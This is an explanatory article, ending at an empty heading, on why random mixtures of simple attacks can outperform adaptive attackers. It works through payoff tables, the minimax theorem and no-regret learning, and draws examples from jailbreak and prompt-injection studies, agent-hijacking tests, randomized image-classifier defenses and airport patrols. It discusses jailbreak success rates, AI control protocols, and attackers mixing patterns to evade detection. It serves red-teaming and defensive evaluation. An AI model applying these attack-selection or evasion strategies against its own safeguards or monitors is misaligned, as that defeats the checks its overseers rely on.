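# Why random mixtures of simple attacks can outperform adaptive attackers against defenses

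## What a random mixture and an adaptive attacker are

People who test the defenses of computer and AI systems have to decide how the attacker in the test chooses what to try. An adaptive attacker studies the defense and learns from each attempt. A random mixture draws each attack at random from a short list of ready-made ones, regardless of what happened before. The adaptive attacker is often stronger, but the random mixture sometimes does better, and an example without computers shows how.

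Suppose a building has two doors and one guard, who can watch only one door a night. A thief who learns from experience returns to a door that worked and switches doors after a failure. Once the guard notices this habit, the guard can predict which door the thief will try, and the thief never gets in again. A second thief chooses a door by coin toss each night and gets in half the time, wherever the guard stands. If the guard instead always watches the same door, the learning thief finds the unguarded one by the second night and uses it from then on, while the coin-tossing thief still picks the wrong door half the time.

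### Attacks, defenses and the people who test them

An attack is an attempt to make a system do something its operators want to prevent. A defense is anything meant to stop attacks, such as the model's training, a filter on its inputs, or a monitor on its actions. A fixed defense stays the same during the attack. A responding defense is one that changes, or whose operators act, after attacks are detected.

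*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. A jailbreak is an attack by the system's own user that gets around restrictions on what the model may output. A prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, with instructions from someone with more authority. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by victim, which is the model's designer in a jailbreak and the user in a prompt injection.

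An AI control protocol is a set of rules and checks meant to keep an AI system's actions safe even if the system works against them. The potential attacker is the AI itself, and a red team plays that role in tests.

### The random mixture and two things it resembles

A simple attack is a fixed recipe that nobody changes in view of the defense it meets. It need not be crude, and it may contain a search of its own. A random mixture is a rule that draws one attack per attempt from a fixed list of such recipes, with fixed probabilities. If the list holds k attacks, with probabilities q₁ to qₖ and success rates s₁ to sₖ against some defense, the mixture succeeds on a single attempt at the rate

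q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₖsₖ.

A mixture's expected success rate is an average of its attacks' success rates, so on a single attempt against a fixed defense, it cannot exceed the success rate of the best attack in the mixture. Any advantage must come from other conditions, such as repeated attempts, a defender who changes the defense, or an attacker who does not know which attack is best.

Unlike a random mixture, the union runs every attack on the list against each target and counts the target as broken if any attack succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends this scoring for image classifiers, with many attacks run and the best one kept for each image. Suppose two attacks each break half of the targets, and the halves do not overlap. The union breaks all of them, using two attempts per target. An even mixture breaks, on average,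 half on the first draw, three quarters by the second and seven eighths by the third, so with enough draws it approaches the union.

If targets always reacted the same way, repeating one of those two attacks would never succeed on more than half of them. But language models usually sample their answers, so the same input can fail once and succeed later. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to the small model Llama 2-7B without using any attack. Another language model, acting as judge, found no harmful answers when each request was sent once, but when each was sent 100 times, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A mixture that beats a single attempt may therefore do so only because it gets more tries, and a fair test gives the attack it is compared with the same number.

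A mixture is random only in its choice among attacks that somebody designed to work, so it differs from random inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) notes that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

### Three kinds of adaptation

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense. The attacker can make these changes while preparing the attack, during an attempt, or between attempts.

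Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one that someone builds after a defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense. Such attacks are needed because a standard attack can fail even when the defense is still vulnerable. For example, some defenses for image classifiers scramble the gradient, the signal an attack uses to choose how to change an image. Carlini and colleagues explain that gradient-based attacks then fail even though images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who knows about the scrambling can find them another way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tailored attacks to thirteen published defenses and got around all of them. Nearly all thirteen had already faced attacks that the defenses' designers called adaptive, often ones borrowed from earlier work on other defenses.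 No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much tailoring can add in the tests behind *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). The strongest existing prompt injection took over an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, in 11% of scenarios. Red teamers then wrote new attacks for that particular model, and the best of these succeeded in 81% of scenarios on tasks they had not used while writing. The new attacks also worked, unchanged, in three other simulated workplaces. Once written, a tailored attack can be reused as a fixed attack and added to the list to try against the next defense.

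Search within an attempt needs no prior knowledge of the defense, only some response from it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a version in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. Nasr and colleagues describe the general form as a loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, selecting the better ones and updating the next proposals. The score may be based on the target model's internals, the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, or only the text it returns. A pure search keeps no information after the attempt ends.

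The first thief learns across attempts, using the results against one target to help choose the attack against the next. Human contestants do this too. CAISI has analyzed data from a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. A machine attacker can also learn across attempts through training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that trains against itself, playing attacker and defender in turn. After training, it produced more varied attacks, and as defender it had learned to stop attacks that it had at first let through.

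Researchers disagree about which attacks count as "adaptive". One common jailbreak grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak branches based on the target's replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) classes it as adaptive because it reacts to refusals. Nasr and colleagues do not call it adaptive when a tester runs it off the shelf on a small budget, because nobody has fitted it to the defense. Both usages are reasonable, but the same program can count as adaptive under one and simple under the other, so a comparison of simple and adaptive attackers needs to specify the kind of adaptation.

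### The payoff table

In game theory, the contest between an attacker and a defender can be written as a payoff table. Each row is an attack, each column is one of the defender's options, and each cell gives the rate at which that attack succeeds against that option. The game is zero-sum if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the opponent.

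Nguyen and colleagues measured eight attacks against three small models. Two of the attacks are enough to show how such a table works. Each entry is the share of 50 harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, according to the same judge model.

| Attack | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording | 22% | 100% | 36% |
| Fictional scenario | 30% | 32% | 50% |

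Suppose an operator can deploy only Vicuna or Qwen3. The attacker's best response to Vicuna is persuasion. An operator who expects persuasion prefers Qwen3, which lowers persuasion's success rate from 100% to 36%. The fictional scenario works better than persuasion against Qwen3, so the attacker switches to it, and an operator who expects that switch returns to Vicuna. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and either side does worse when the other can predict its choice. Both sides can therefore benefit from choosing at random, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the result each can guarantee by doing so with the right probabilities.

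If the operator can also use Llama 2, that model is the best response to both attacks. The attacker then does best with the fictional scenario, and the rate settles at 30% because neither side can gain by switching. Randomizing doesn't help the attacker here. Whether a mixture helps in this kind of game depends on the numbers in the table, and adding one column can change the answer.

The attacks in this table had unequal numbers of tries. Persuasion had five per request, one for each of five techniques, which makes it a small union of attacks, while the fictional scenario had one. Defenses also cost money. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), a study of corrupted training data, uses attack success probabilities in its table but also includes the defender's spending on protection, so the defender's loss no longer equals the attacker's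 gain.

### Four meanings of "outperform"

Suppose a defense protects 90 targets. An adaptive attacker has settled on one attack that always works on 54 of them and never on the other 36. A random mixture chooses among three weaker attacks with equal probability. Each weaker attack always works on a separate set of 30 targets and never on the rest.

| Measure | Adaptive attacker, settled on one attack | Random mixture of three |
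|---|---|---|
| Share of targets broken on a single attempt | 60% | 33% |
| Share broken at least once in five attempts | 60% | 87% |
| Different weaknesses found | 1 | 3 |
| Share broken on a single attempt after the defender blocks one attack in use | 0% | 22% |

The adaptive attacker does better on the first measure and worse on the others. An attacker who kept adapting after each failure could do as well on those, if it had enough feedback and time.

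Published figures often mix the first two measures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% in 90 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a well-known result in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring jailbreak could use the best of 392 samples per request, while the other had only one sample.

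The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared the fictional scenario, which stays the same on every attempt, with an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal. When the fictional scenario got one response per request and the rewriting attack got up to 25, the rewriting attack won by 64% to 32%. When each got at most five, the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

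The formula assumes that every target is equally hard, which is rarely true. CAISI repeated each of five injections 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. The same attack worked far more often on some tasks than on others, and on hard targets, trying a different attack may help more than repeating the same one.

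Counting different failures rewards an attacker for variety. Against Claude Fable 5.1, Franco found that tree search did slightly better than one-shot persuasion overall, succeeding in 8.75% of attempts compared with 7.63%. But persuasion did better on criminal and economic requests, by 15.7% to 11.3%. A red team that kept only tree search would have underrated the model's weakness to persuasion on those requests. The count depends on how one decides which failures are the same, and a rule that treats too many as different can make any varied attacker look productive.

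Success after the defense has responded matters most to an attacker who expects to return, and a test against a fixed system can't measure it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner similarly conclude that when someone modifies a defense after an evaluation, a tester's attack is adaptive only if it accounts for the new version.

### A conditional claim

Whether a random mixture outperforms an adaptive attacker depends on the measure used and the conditions of the test. One condition is whether the defense responds to the attacker, since a fixed defense cannot exploit a predictable one. Another is whether the attacker gets useful feedback. An attacker who injects text into a system and sees only an ordinary answer may not know whether the injection worked. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes this case, in which the testers had to give the attacking model a separate grader before it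 could adapt.

Budget matters because search and learning use up attempts before they produce better attacks. When Nasr and colleagues put almost no limit on computation and tailored their methods to each target, they broke twelve language-model defenses, succeeding on more than 90% of attempts against most of them.

The last condition is that the list contains effective attacks. Franco tried fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, 46,956 times on each of two Claude models. These attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A random mixture of such attacks would be weak on a single attempt, whatever the probabilities. The success rate of one-shot persuasion, which also uses no feedback, ranged from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1, so an attack can be nearly useless against one model and close to the best available against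 its successor.

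## What a random mixture guarantees against any defense

If an attacker always uses the same attack, its success rate depends on which defense the defender chooses. Choosing at random among several attacks can remove that dependence. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, the highest success rate an attacker can guarantee by randomizing over attacks equals the lowest rate a defender can guarantee by randomizing over defenses.

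### The minimax theorem in one table

Suppose an attacker has attacks A and B, and a defender can run the system in setting a or setting b.

| | Setting a | Setting b | Guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Attack B | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Even mixture of A and B | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The guaranteed rate is the lower of the two rates in each row. A alone guarantees 10% and B alone guarantees 20%. The even mixture gets the average of 10% and 80% in setting a, and the average of 70% and 20% in setting b. Both averages are 45%, so the mixture guarantees 45% whichever setting the defender chooses.

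Even weights are best here. Let q be the probability of drawing A. The mixture succeeds 80 − 70q percent of the time in setting a and 20 + 50q percent of the time in setting b. Raising q lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 1/2.

The defender can do the same calculation. Running setting a with probability 5/12 and setting b with probability 7/12 holds both attacks to 45%. No attacker can expect more than 45% against this defender, and no defender can push the even mixture below 45%. In general, write sᵢⱼ for the success rate of attack i in setting j, qᵢ for the attacker's probabilities and pⱼ for the defender's. The theorem is that

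max over q of (min over j of Σᵢ qᵢsᵢⱼ) = min over p of (max over i of Σⱼ pⱼsᵢⱼ).

The number on both sides is the value of the game.

Without randomization, the two sides of the equation can differ. The best single attack, B, guarantees the attacker 20%, while the best single setting, b, holds the attacker only to 70%. The result then depends on who moves second. If the defender foresees the attacker's next choice, the attacker gets 10% with A or 20% with B. If the attacker knows that the system will stay in setting a, he uses B and gets 80%. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, is named for this advantage, which attackers have whenever a defense stays the same while they study it.

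A mixture with the right weights protects whoever has to move first. Even a defender who knows that the attacker is tossing a fair coin between A and B, and has a full record of past attacks, cannot get the attacker's success rate below 45% on the next attempt. If the rates in the table apply independently to each attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 95%, however the defender switches settings. An attacker who repeats B five times against a defender who expects it has a 67% chance.

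The even mixture cannot exploit a defender's mistakes, because it gets 45% against a careless defender too. If the system stays in setting a, an attacker who tries each attack ten times and then keeps the better one will average 45% during the trial, the same as the mixture, and 80% after picking B.

### What the guarantee depends on

The argument assumes that the payoffs are zero-sum, that the table lists every option with its correct success rate, and that the defender cannot foresee the draws.

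Of these, the zero-sum premise matters least for the guarantee. The even mixture succeeds 45% of the time whatever the defender wants, because the calculation uses only success rates. The premise does matter for the claim that an attacker cannot expect to do better. Suppose setting b also blocks many honest users, so the operator nearly always runs setting a. An attacker who knows this should use B, which will succeed close to 80% of the time. The attacker may also care about the cost of an attack or the risk of losing an account, so a guaranteed success rate does not ensure a profit.

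The second premise is more fragile because the theorem does not cover defenses missing from the table. If the defender introduces a new setting that stops both attacks 95% of the time, the guarantee drops from 45% to 5%. Small errors in the listed rates do less harm. A mixture's rate is an average of the rates in the table, so if each is off by at most five points, the guarantee is too. An attacker who does not know the rates can still approach the value of the game with certain learning algorithms, but only after enough rounds of feedback.

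The third premise fails when the attacker follows a pattern. People who try to act randomly often switch too much. With two attacks, someone who never uses the same one twice in a row alternates between them, and a defender who notices can hold that attacker to 10% and 20% in turn, an average of 15%.

The premise also fails if the defender can recognize the attack before responding to it. Many defenses for language models work this way, since a filter reads a request before the model answers. If the filter can tell A from B, the operator can apply setting a to every A and setting b to every B. The even mixture then gets 15%, while using B every time would get 20%. A mixture therefore helps most against defenders who must choose their protection in advance, or whose filters cannot tell the attacks apart.

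### Weak attacks dilute a mixture

The best weights in the worked table are even only by coincidence. Suppose the attacker adds attacks C and D, which succeed 40% and 5% of the time, respectively, in either setting.

| Attacker's choice | Rate in either setting |
|---|---|
| A and B, evenly | 45% |
| A, B and C, evenly | 43% |
| A, B, C and D, evenly | 34% |
| C alone | 40% |

The even mixture of four attacks does worse than C alone. The theorem still holds, because the best mixture gives C and D no weight and keeps the 45% guarantee. D is plainly a bad attack. The reason to leave out C is less obvious, since C guarantees more than A or B does alone. But C succeeds 40% of the time, while a coin toss between A and B succeeds 45% of the time. If C succeeded 50% of the time in both settings, the attacker should use only C.

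An attacker might still keep C in the mixture in case the table is incomplete. If the defender finds an unlisted setting that stops both A and B, a small weight on C preserves some chance of success. Until then, that weight slightly lowers the attacker's chance of success on every attempt.

The best mixture of two good attacks can also be uneven. Suppose an operator must choose between the models Vicuna and Qwen3, and the attacker mixes persuasion with the fictional scenario. At the success rates Nguyen and colleagues measured, an even mixture guarantees a success rate of at least 43%, whichever model the operator chooses. Using persuasion only 22% of the time raises that guarantee to 47%, because persuasion does much worse against Qwen3 than against Vicuna.

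Even weights are right when the options are interchangeable. *Defending via strategic ML selection* (Farchi, Shehory and Barash, 2019) analyzes a defender whose model can learn from any one of n measurements that carry the same information, while an attacker corrupts one of them. Both sides do best by choosing at random with equal probability, so the attacker hits the measurement in use with probability 1/n. To test whether measurements can be interchangeable, Farchi and colleagues divided the 784 pixels of each clothing picture into groups and drew one pixel at random from each group. With 250 to 300 groups, the model was about 77% accurate, compared with 79% when it used every pixel. They add that if the options differ in quality, the weights should differ too.

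### Inspections and patrols

Security planners faced the same problem long before machine learning. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who wants to break a rule unobserved. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) traces these games to Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler, who modeled a customs inspector and a smuggler.

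In a simple version, the smuggler must cross a border on one of ten nights and the inspector can search on only one of them. A smuggler who picks the night at random has a 90% chance of getting through, whatever the inspector does. If the inspector also picks a night at random, no smuggler can do better than that. A smuggler who always crosses on the same night will be caught every time once the inspector learns which night it is.

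At Los Angeles International Airport, the police, as defenders, randomize their schedules. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes software that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints there since August 2007 and patrols by dog teams since November 2007. The police had too few officers to cover every road and terminal, and potential attackers could watch them for weeks before acting. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that under the old schedule, checkpoints followed a fixed, repeating sequence, so an observer could work out which one would operate on a given day.

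The software starts from a list of every combination of posts the officers could cover and every target an attacker could choose, along with the option of not attacking. Experts supply payoffs for both sides. The software then finds the probabilities that serve the police best, assuming that each type of attacker learns those probabilities and picks the most attractive target, and uses them to draw a schedule. Pita and colleagues give the example of two checkpoints and three roads, one much less important than the others. A likely solution covers the two important roads together 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Each important road then has a checkpoint 85% of the time and the minor road 30%, often enough that an attacker cannot count on finding it open.

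Even weights would do worse here. For one Friday, Pita and colleagues calculated that six dog teams assigned evenly would give the police a payoff of −1.47 in the model's units, while three teams with computed weights would give 1.37 and six would give 4.50. These figures come from the same model that produced the weights, so they hold only if the experts' payoffs are right. Taylor and colleagues warn that changes in the payoffs can alter the best schedule arbitrarily, but when they quadrupled the police's loss from successful attacks in one check, the schedules hardly changed.

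There is less evidence from outside the model. Taylor and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers played pirates-and-treasure, a game that imitates choosing an airport terminal to attack. The computed weights beat equal weights in every condition, from volunteers who saw none of the defense to volunteers who saw all of it. Nobody can directly count the attackers who stayed away from the real airport. Officers there did find weapons at checkpoints that the software had scheduled, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment.

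The airport game is not zero-sum, since an attacker may gain publicity even from a failed attack, and this changes what randomizing can do. Pita and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game between a leader, who commits to a choice first, and a follower, who sees it and responds. The leader's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
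| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays top, which is better whatever the follower does. The follower then plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead publicly commits to a coin toss between top and bottom, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so plays right, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. Announcing the mixture raises the leader's payoff and leaves the follower's average at 1. In a zero-sum game, one side can gain only what the other loses, and announcing the best mixture neither helps nor hurts.

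The airport results support randomizing when the other side can observe one's choices. An attacker is in that position when the defender keeps logs and adjusts to them. If the attacker strikes only once and leaves no trace, the defender has nothing to base a prediction on.

### Hiding among honest users

Attackers often randomize to look like other users, a reason the worked table leaves out. Dritsoula and colleagues model a defender who sees a user's pattern of activity and must decide whether the user is an attacker. Each pattern gives the attacker a certain reward, and detection brings a fixed loss. The defender gains what the attacker loses but also incurs a penalty for every honest user flagged by mistake.

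The attacker's best strategy is to mix only the most rewarding patterns. For any pattern that the defender flags some of the time, the probability of using it is

(honest users per attacker) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of detection) × (share of honest users who show the pattern).

Suppose there are nine honest users for every attacker, and detecting an attacker is worth as much as avoiding six false alarms. Since 9/6 = 1.5, the attacker uses a pattern common to 20% of honest users 30% of the time. At that rate, flagging the pattern gains the defender 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 per attacker in detections and loses 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 in false alarms. The defender would always flag the pattern if the attacker used it more often, and never flag it if the attacker used it less often, in which case the attacker would be missing chances to use it safely.

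The defender also randomizes, by drawing a random threshold and flagging any pattern whose reward to an attacker exceeds it. More rewarding patterns are therefore more likely to be detected, and the added risk exactly cancels the extra reward.

This game is not zero-sum either, because only the defender incurs a loss from false alarms. But the attacker's choice doesn't affect how many honest users the defender flags, so this loss doesn't change which attack is best. Dritsoula and colleagues use this to show that the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum one. The defender's mixture again guarantees a minimum payoff.

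The result depends on the attacker keeping the reward even after detection. This is true of a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it, but not of spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it. The attacker also needs to know how honest users behave, which takes much more knowledge than choosing attacks at random. Mixing attacks this way gains nothing if none of them looks like ordinary use.

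### Randomized image classifiers

Researchers have also tested randomization by the defender in image classification, and their results show how a guarantee can fail. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) begins with an example in which both the attacker and the defender need to randomize. Images are points on a line. Half are at 0 and belong to the first class, and the rest are split equally between −1 and +1 and belong to the second. The attacker may move each point by up to one unit. The defender has a left classifier, which assigns points near −1 to the second class and everything else to the first, and a right classifier, which does the same for points near +1.

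Without an attack, either classifier gets 25% of the images wrong. An attacker who knows which one is in use can raise this to 100% by moving the outer points to the center and the center points to the side where that classifier expects the second class. If the defender instead picks a classifier by coin toss for each image, the attacker must guess which way to move the center points. The defender still misclassifies all the outer points but only half of the center points, so the error rate falls to 75%.

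The attacker also needs to randomize. If the attacker always moves the center points to the right, the defender can use only the left classifier and cut the error rate to 50%. An attacker who moves each center point left or right at random keeps the error rate at 75% whichever classifier the defender uses.

Von Neumann's theorem covers finite tables, but an attacker can alter an image in infinitely many ways. Meunier and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the value is still the same whichever side moves first, as long as both may randomize. They also proved that the attacker gains nothing from randomizing against a given classifier, even one that randomizes with known probabilities, because some fixed alteration of each image does at least as well. An attacker therefore has reason to randomize only when the defender has not yet chosen a classifier.

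A year earlier, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) had turned the idea into a practical defense in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They proved that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better in the worst case, provided the attacker incurs a small penalty for each change. They also showed that an attack that works on every classifier is never the best attack against any of them, just as the even mixture in the worked table works in both settings without being the best attack in either.

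Pinot and colleagues built a randomized defense from two classifiers. They trained one to resist attacks and the other on images altered to fool the first, then chose between them at random for each input. They tested the defense on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using a gradient-based attack they had adapted to the mixture. The defense classified 55% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for the standard method, a single classifier trained to resist attacks.

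The gain disappeared under a better attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the adapted attack had a basic flaw. At each step, it changed the image in the direction that most increased the two classifiers' average loss, a smooth measure of how wrong their predictions are. If the classifiers are weak in different directions, the attack's direction lies somewhere in between, and changing the image that way may fool neither. Fooling just one would have made the defense fail whenever the defender drew that classifier.

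Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack works on the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the defense's expected accuracy. They compared the two attacks on versions of the defense they trained themselves. The results below are for ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | Standard gradient attack | 45.7% |
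| Random choice of two | Adapted gradient attack | 61.1% |
| Random choice of two | One classifier at a time | 40.7% |

By the better test, the randomized defense was weaker than the single classifier it was meant to improve on. The same reversal appeared with all five network designs and all four image collections tested. Running the adapted gradient attack from ten random starting points did not expose the problem, because each run still optimized for the wrong goal. The measured accuracy even rose slightly, to 63%.

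The defense's best weights also changed. It had seemed strongest under the adapted gradient attack when it used the first classifier about 90% of the time, but under the new attack it was strongest when it used that classifier every time. The additional classifier diluted the defense, much as attack D dilutes a mixture of attacks.

This is consistent with the minimax theorem, because a guarantee covers only the attacks in the table, and the strongest attack was missing from it. Likewise, an attacker who mixes attacks from a fixed list may face a defense that nobody listed.

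Other randomized defenses have failed in similar ways. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre report in *Lattice Climber Attack* that Athalye and colleagues broke a defense that randomly transformed its inputs and had won a 2017 competition. Another defense, which used many random transformations, looked strong on a large image collection until researchers broke it three years later. RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, now counts randomness during classification as a reason to exclude an entry because randomness often makes gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust.

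Gnecco Heredia and colleagues then found that Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack can miss a change that fools several classifiers at once, because it goes through them one at a time. The older gradient attack can miss a change that fools only one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' own attack keeps a pool of classifiers that the current change already fools and tries to add others without losing any. Against the more robust mixtures, it lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points more than Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack did. The older gradient attack was still the best of the three against some mixtures whose classifiers shared weaknesses.

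Even this attack may not find the worst case. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that finding the best attack on a mixture is computationally hard even when the classifiers are linear, the simplest kind, so measured accuracy may overstate a mixture's robustness. In their tests, a mixture's robustness depended largely on that of its individual classifiers, and mixtures often did no better than a single model.

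## How a learning attacker can be predicted, misled or slowed

Unlike a random mixture, an attacker who learns from each attempt can exploit a careless defender. But the defender may predict the next attack from the record of past ones, or manipulate that record to steer the attacker. The campaign may also end before the attacker has learned enough.

### Prediction

The thief from earlier faces a guard who can watch only one of two doors, and learns after each night which door was unguarded. This game is called matching pennies, because one player wins when the two choices match and the other wins when they differ. A natural way for the thief to learn, called Follow-the-Leader, is to pick the door that would have worked most often so far, and the left door if there is a tie.

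Suppose the guard knows the thief's rule and predicts each choice by applying it to the same record. On the first night the doors are tied, so the thief tries the left door and the guard is there. The right door would have worked, so the thief tries it on the second night and finds the guard there. Each door would now have worked once, so the thief returns to the left door. The thief fails on all 100 nights, whereas a thief who tossed a coin would get in on about 50.

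Regret is how much less a learner earned than the best single choice would have earned over the same rounds. Each door was unguarded on 50 nights, so the thief, who never succeeded, has a regret of 50, or half a success per night, and that rate stays the same however long the game lasts. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks toward zero over time, whatever the opponent does. No deterministic rule achieves this, because an opponent who can compute the next choice can always block it. If the attacker has ten attacks and the defender can block one per round, a predictable attacker still gets nothing in 100 rounds, although at least one attack would have worked 90 times or more.

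*Adaptive Hedge* (2011) describes Follow-the-Leader as very effective when the losses are not antagonistic. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) shows that Follow-the-Leader's regret is at most the number of times one choice overtakes another. Against a fixed defense, a clearly better attack soon takes the lead and keeps it, but the guard in the example makes the lead change every night.

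Good learning algorithms avoid this trap by randomizing. Hedge, or multiplicative weights, keeps a running total Rᵢ of what each choice i would have earned and picks i with probability proportional to exp(ηRᵢ). The learning rate η controls how strongly Hedge favors the leader. When η is zero, Hedge picks all choices with equal probability, and when η is very high, it behaves like Follow-the-Leader. For two choices and 100 rounds, a standard η is about 0.24, which gives a door that is one success ahead a 56% chance of being picked.

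The table gives the thief's expected number of successes in 100 nights.

| Thief's rule | Guard watches the thief's likelier door | Guard always watches the left door |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-Leader | 0 | 99 |
| Hedge | 47 | 97 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 |

Hedge loses about three successes against the guard who predicts and gains 47 against the guard who never moves, so prediction mainly endangers badly designed learners. The attacker must also keep its random draws secret, because a defender who knows the starting value of its random number generator can reproduce every choice.

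### Steering a no-regret learner

A learner who randomizes still favors whatever has worked before, and an opponent can plan around that. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) analyzes a repeated game between a learner and an "optimizer" who knows the learner's algorithm. Many common algorithms, including Hedge, are mean-based, which means they almost never pick a choice whose total payoff trails another's by more than a small fraction of the number of rounds. The totals go back to the first round, so old results count as much as recent ones.

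Deng and colleagues give an example in which the learner has three choices. The optimizer's payoff comes first in each cell. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer is aiming for the bottom right cell, but no fixed mixture of top and bottom earns it more than 0 per round against a learner who responds well. If the optimizer plays bottom with probability above one half, the learner plays the middle column and the optimizer loses 2. At one half or below, the optimizer averages at most 0 when the learner plays the right column.

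The optimizer can do better by playing top for 50 rounds and then bottom for 50. Suppose, for simplicity, that the learner always picks the choice with the highest total so far. In the first half it picks left, which earns it 0.1 per round, while middle's total falls to −50. After the switch, left loses 1 per round, so its lead is gone within five rounds and the learner moves to right, whose total is 0. Middle now earns 1 per round but needs the whole second half to make up its deficit, so the learner stays with right and earns nothing. The optimizer collects 2 per round for about 45 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. Deng and colleagues proved that the same plan works against every mean-based learner, with the average approaching 1 in long games.

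The learner's regret is close to zero throughout, because no single choice would have finished with a total above 0, so low regret doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. Swap regret is a stricter measure that also compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by replacing one choice with another every time it came up. Here, playing middle instead of right would have added about 45 points. Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the optimizer cannot gain more in the long run than it would by committing to a fixed mixture.

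*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proved the converse. If an algorithm can incur a swap regret of R, there is a game in which the optimizer earns R/2 more than it would from its best commitment. Keeping swap regret low protects the learner but slows its learning. The swap-regret guarantee cited in the paper grows like √(TN log N) for N choices and T rounds, compared with √(T log N) for ordinary regret. With ten attacks, the swap-regret bound is roughly three times as large, ignoring constants.

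In security, the defender would be the optimizer and the attacker the learner. A defender might leave one weakness open for a while so that attackers specialize in it, then close it when they have little recent experience with anything else. The defender can profit as in the example only if the game is not zero-sum. The optimizer's profit there comes from the bottom right cell, where it gains 2 and the learner loses nothing. In a zero-sum game, every gain for the defender is a loss for the attacker, and a no-regret learner limits such losses. Deng and colleagues also proved that the optimizer cannot beat the best commitment in the long run if the learner has only two choices.

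A no-regret learner that is misled still gets a minimum payoff. The learner in the example ends up with about 0, which it could have guaranteed by always playing right. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for a defender that learns an attacker's preferences from the attacker's responses, when those responses are untruthful. The defender normally ends up with the mixture that guarantees the most against any opponent, which it could have computed without learning about the attacker. In both cases, deception removes the benefit of learning but leaves the learner no worse off than a cautious player who never learns.

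### Limits on exploitation

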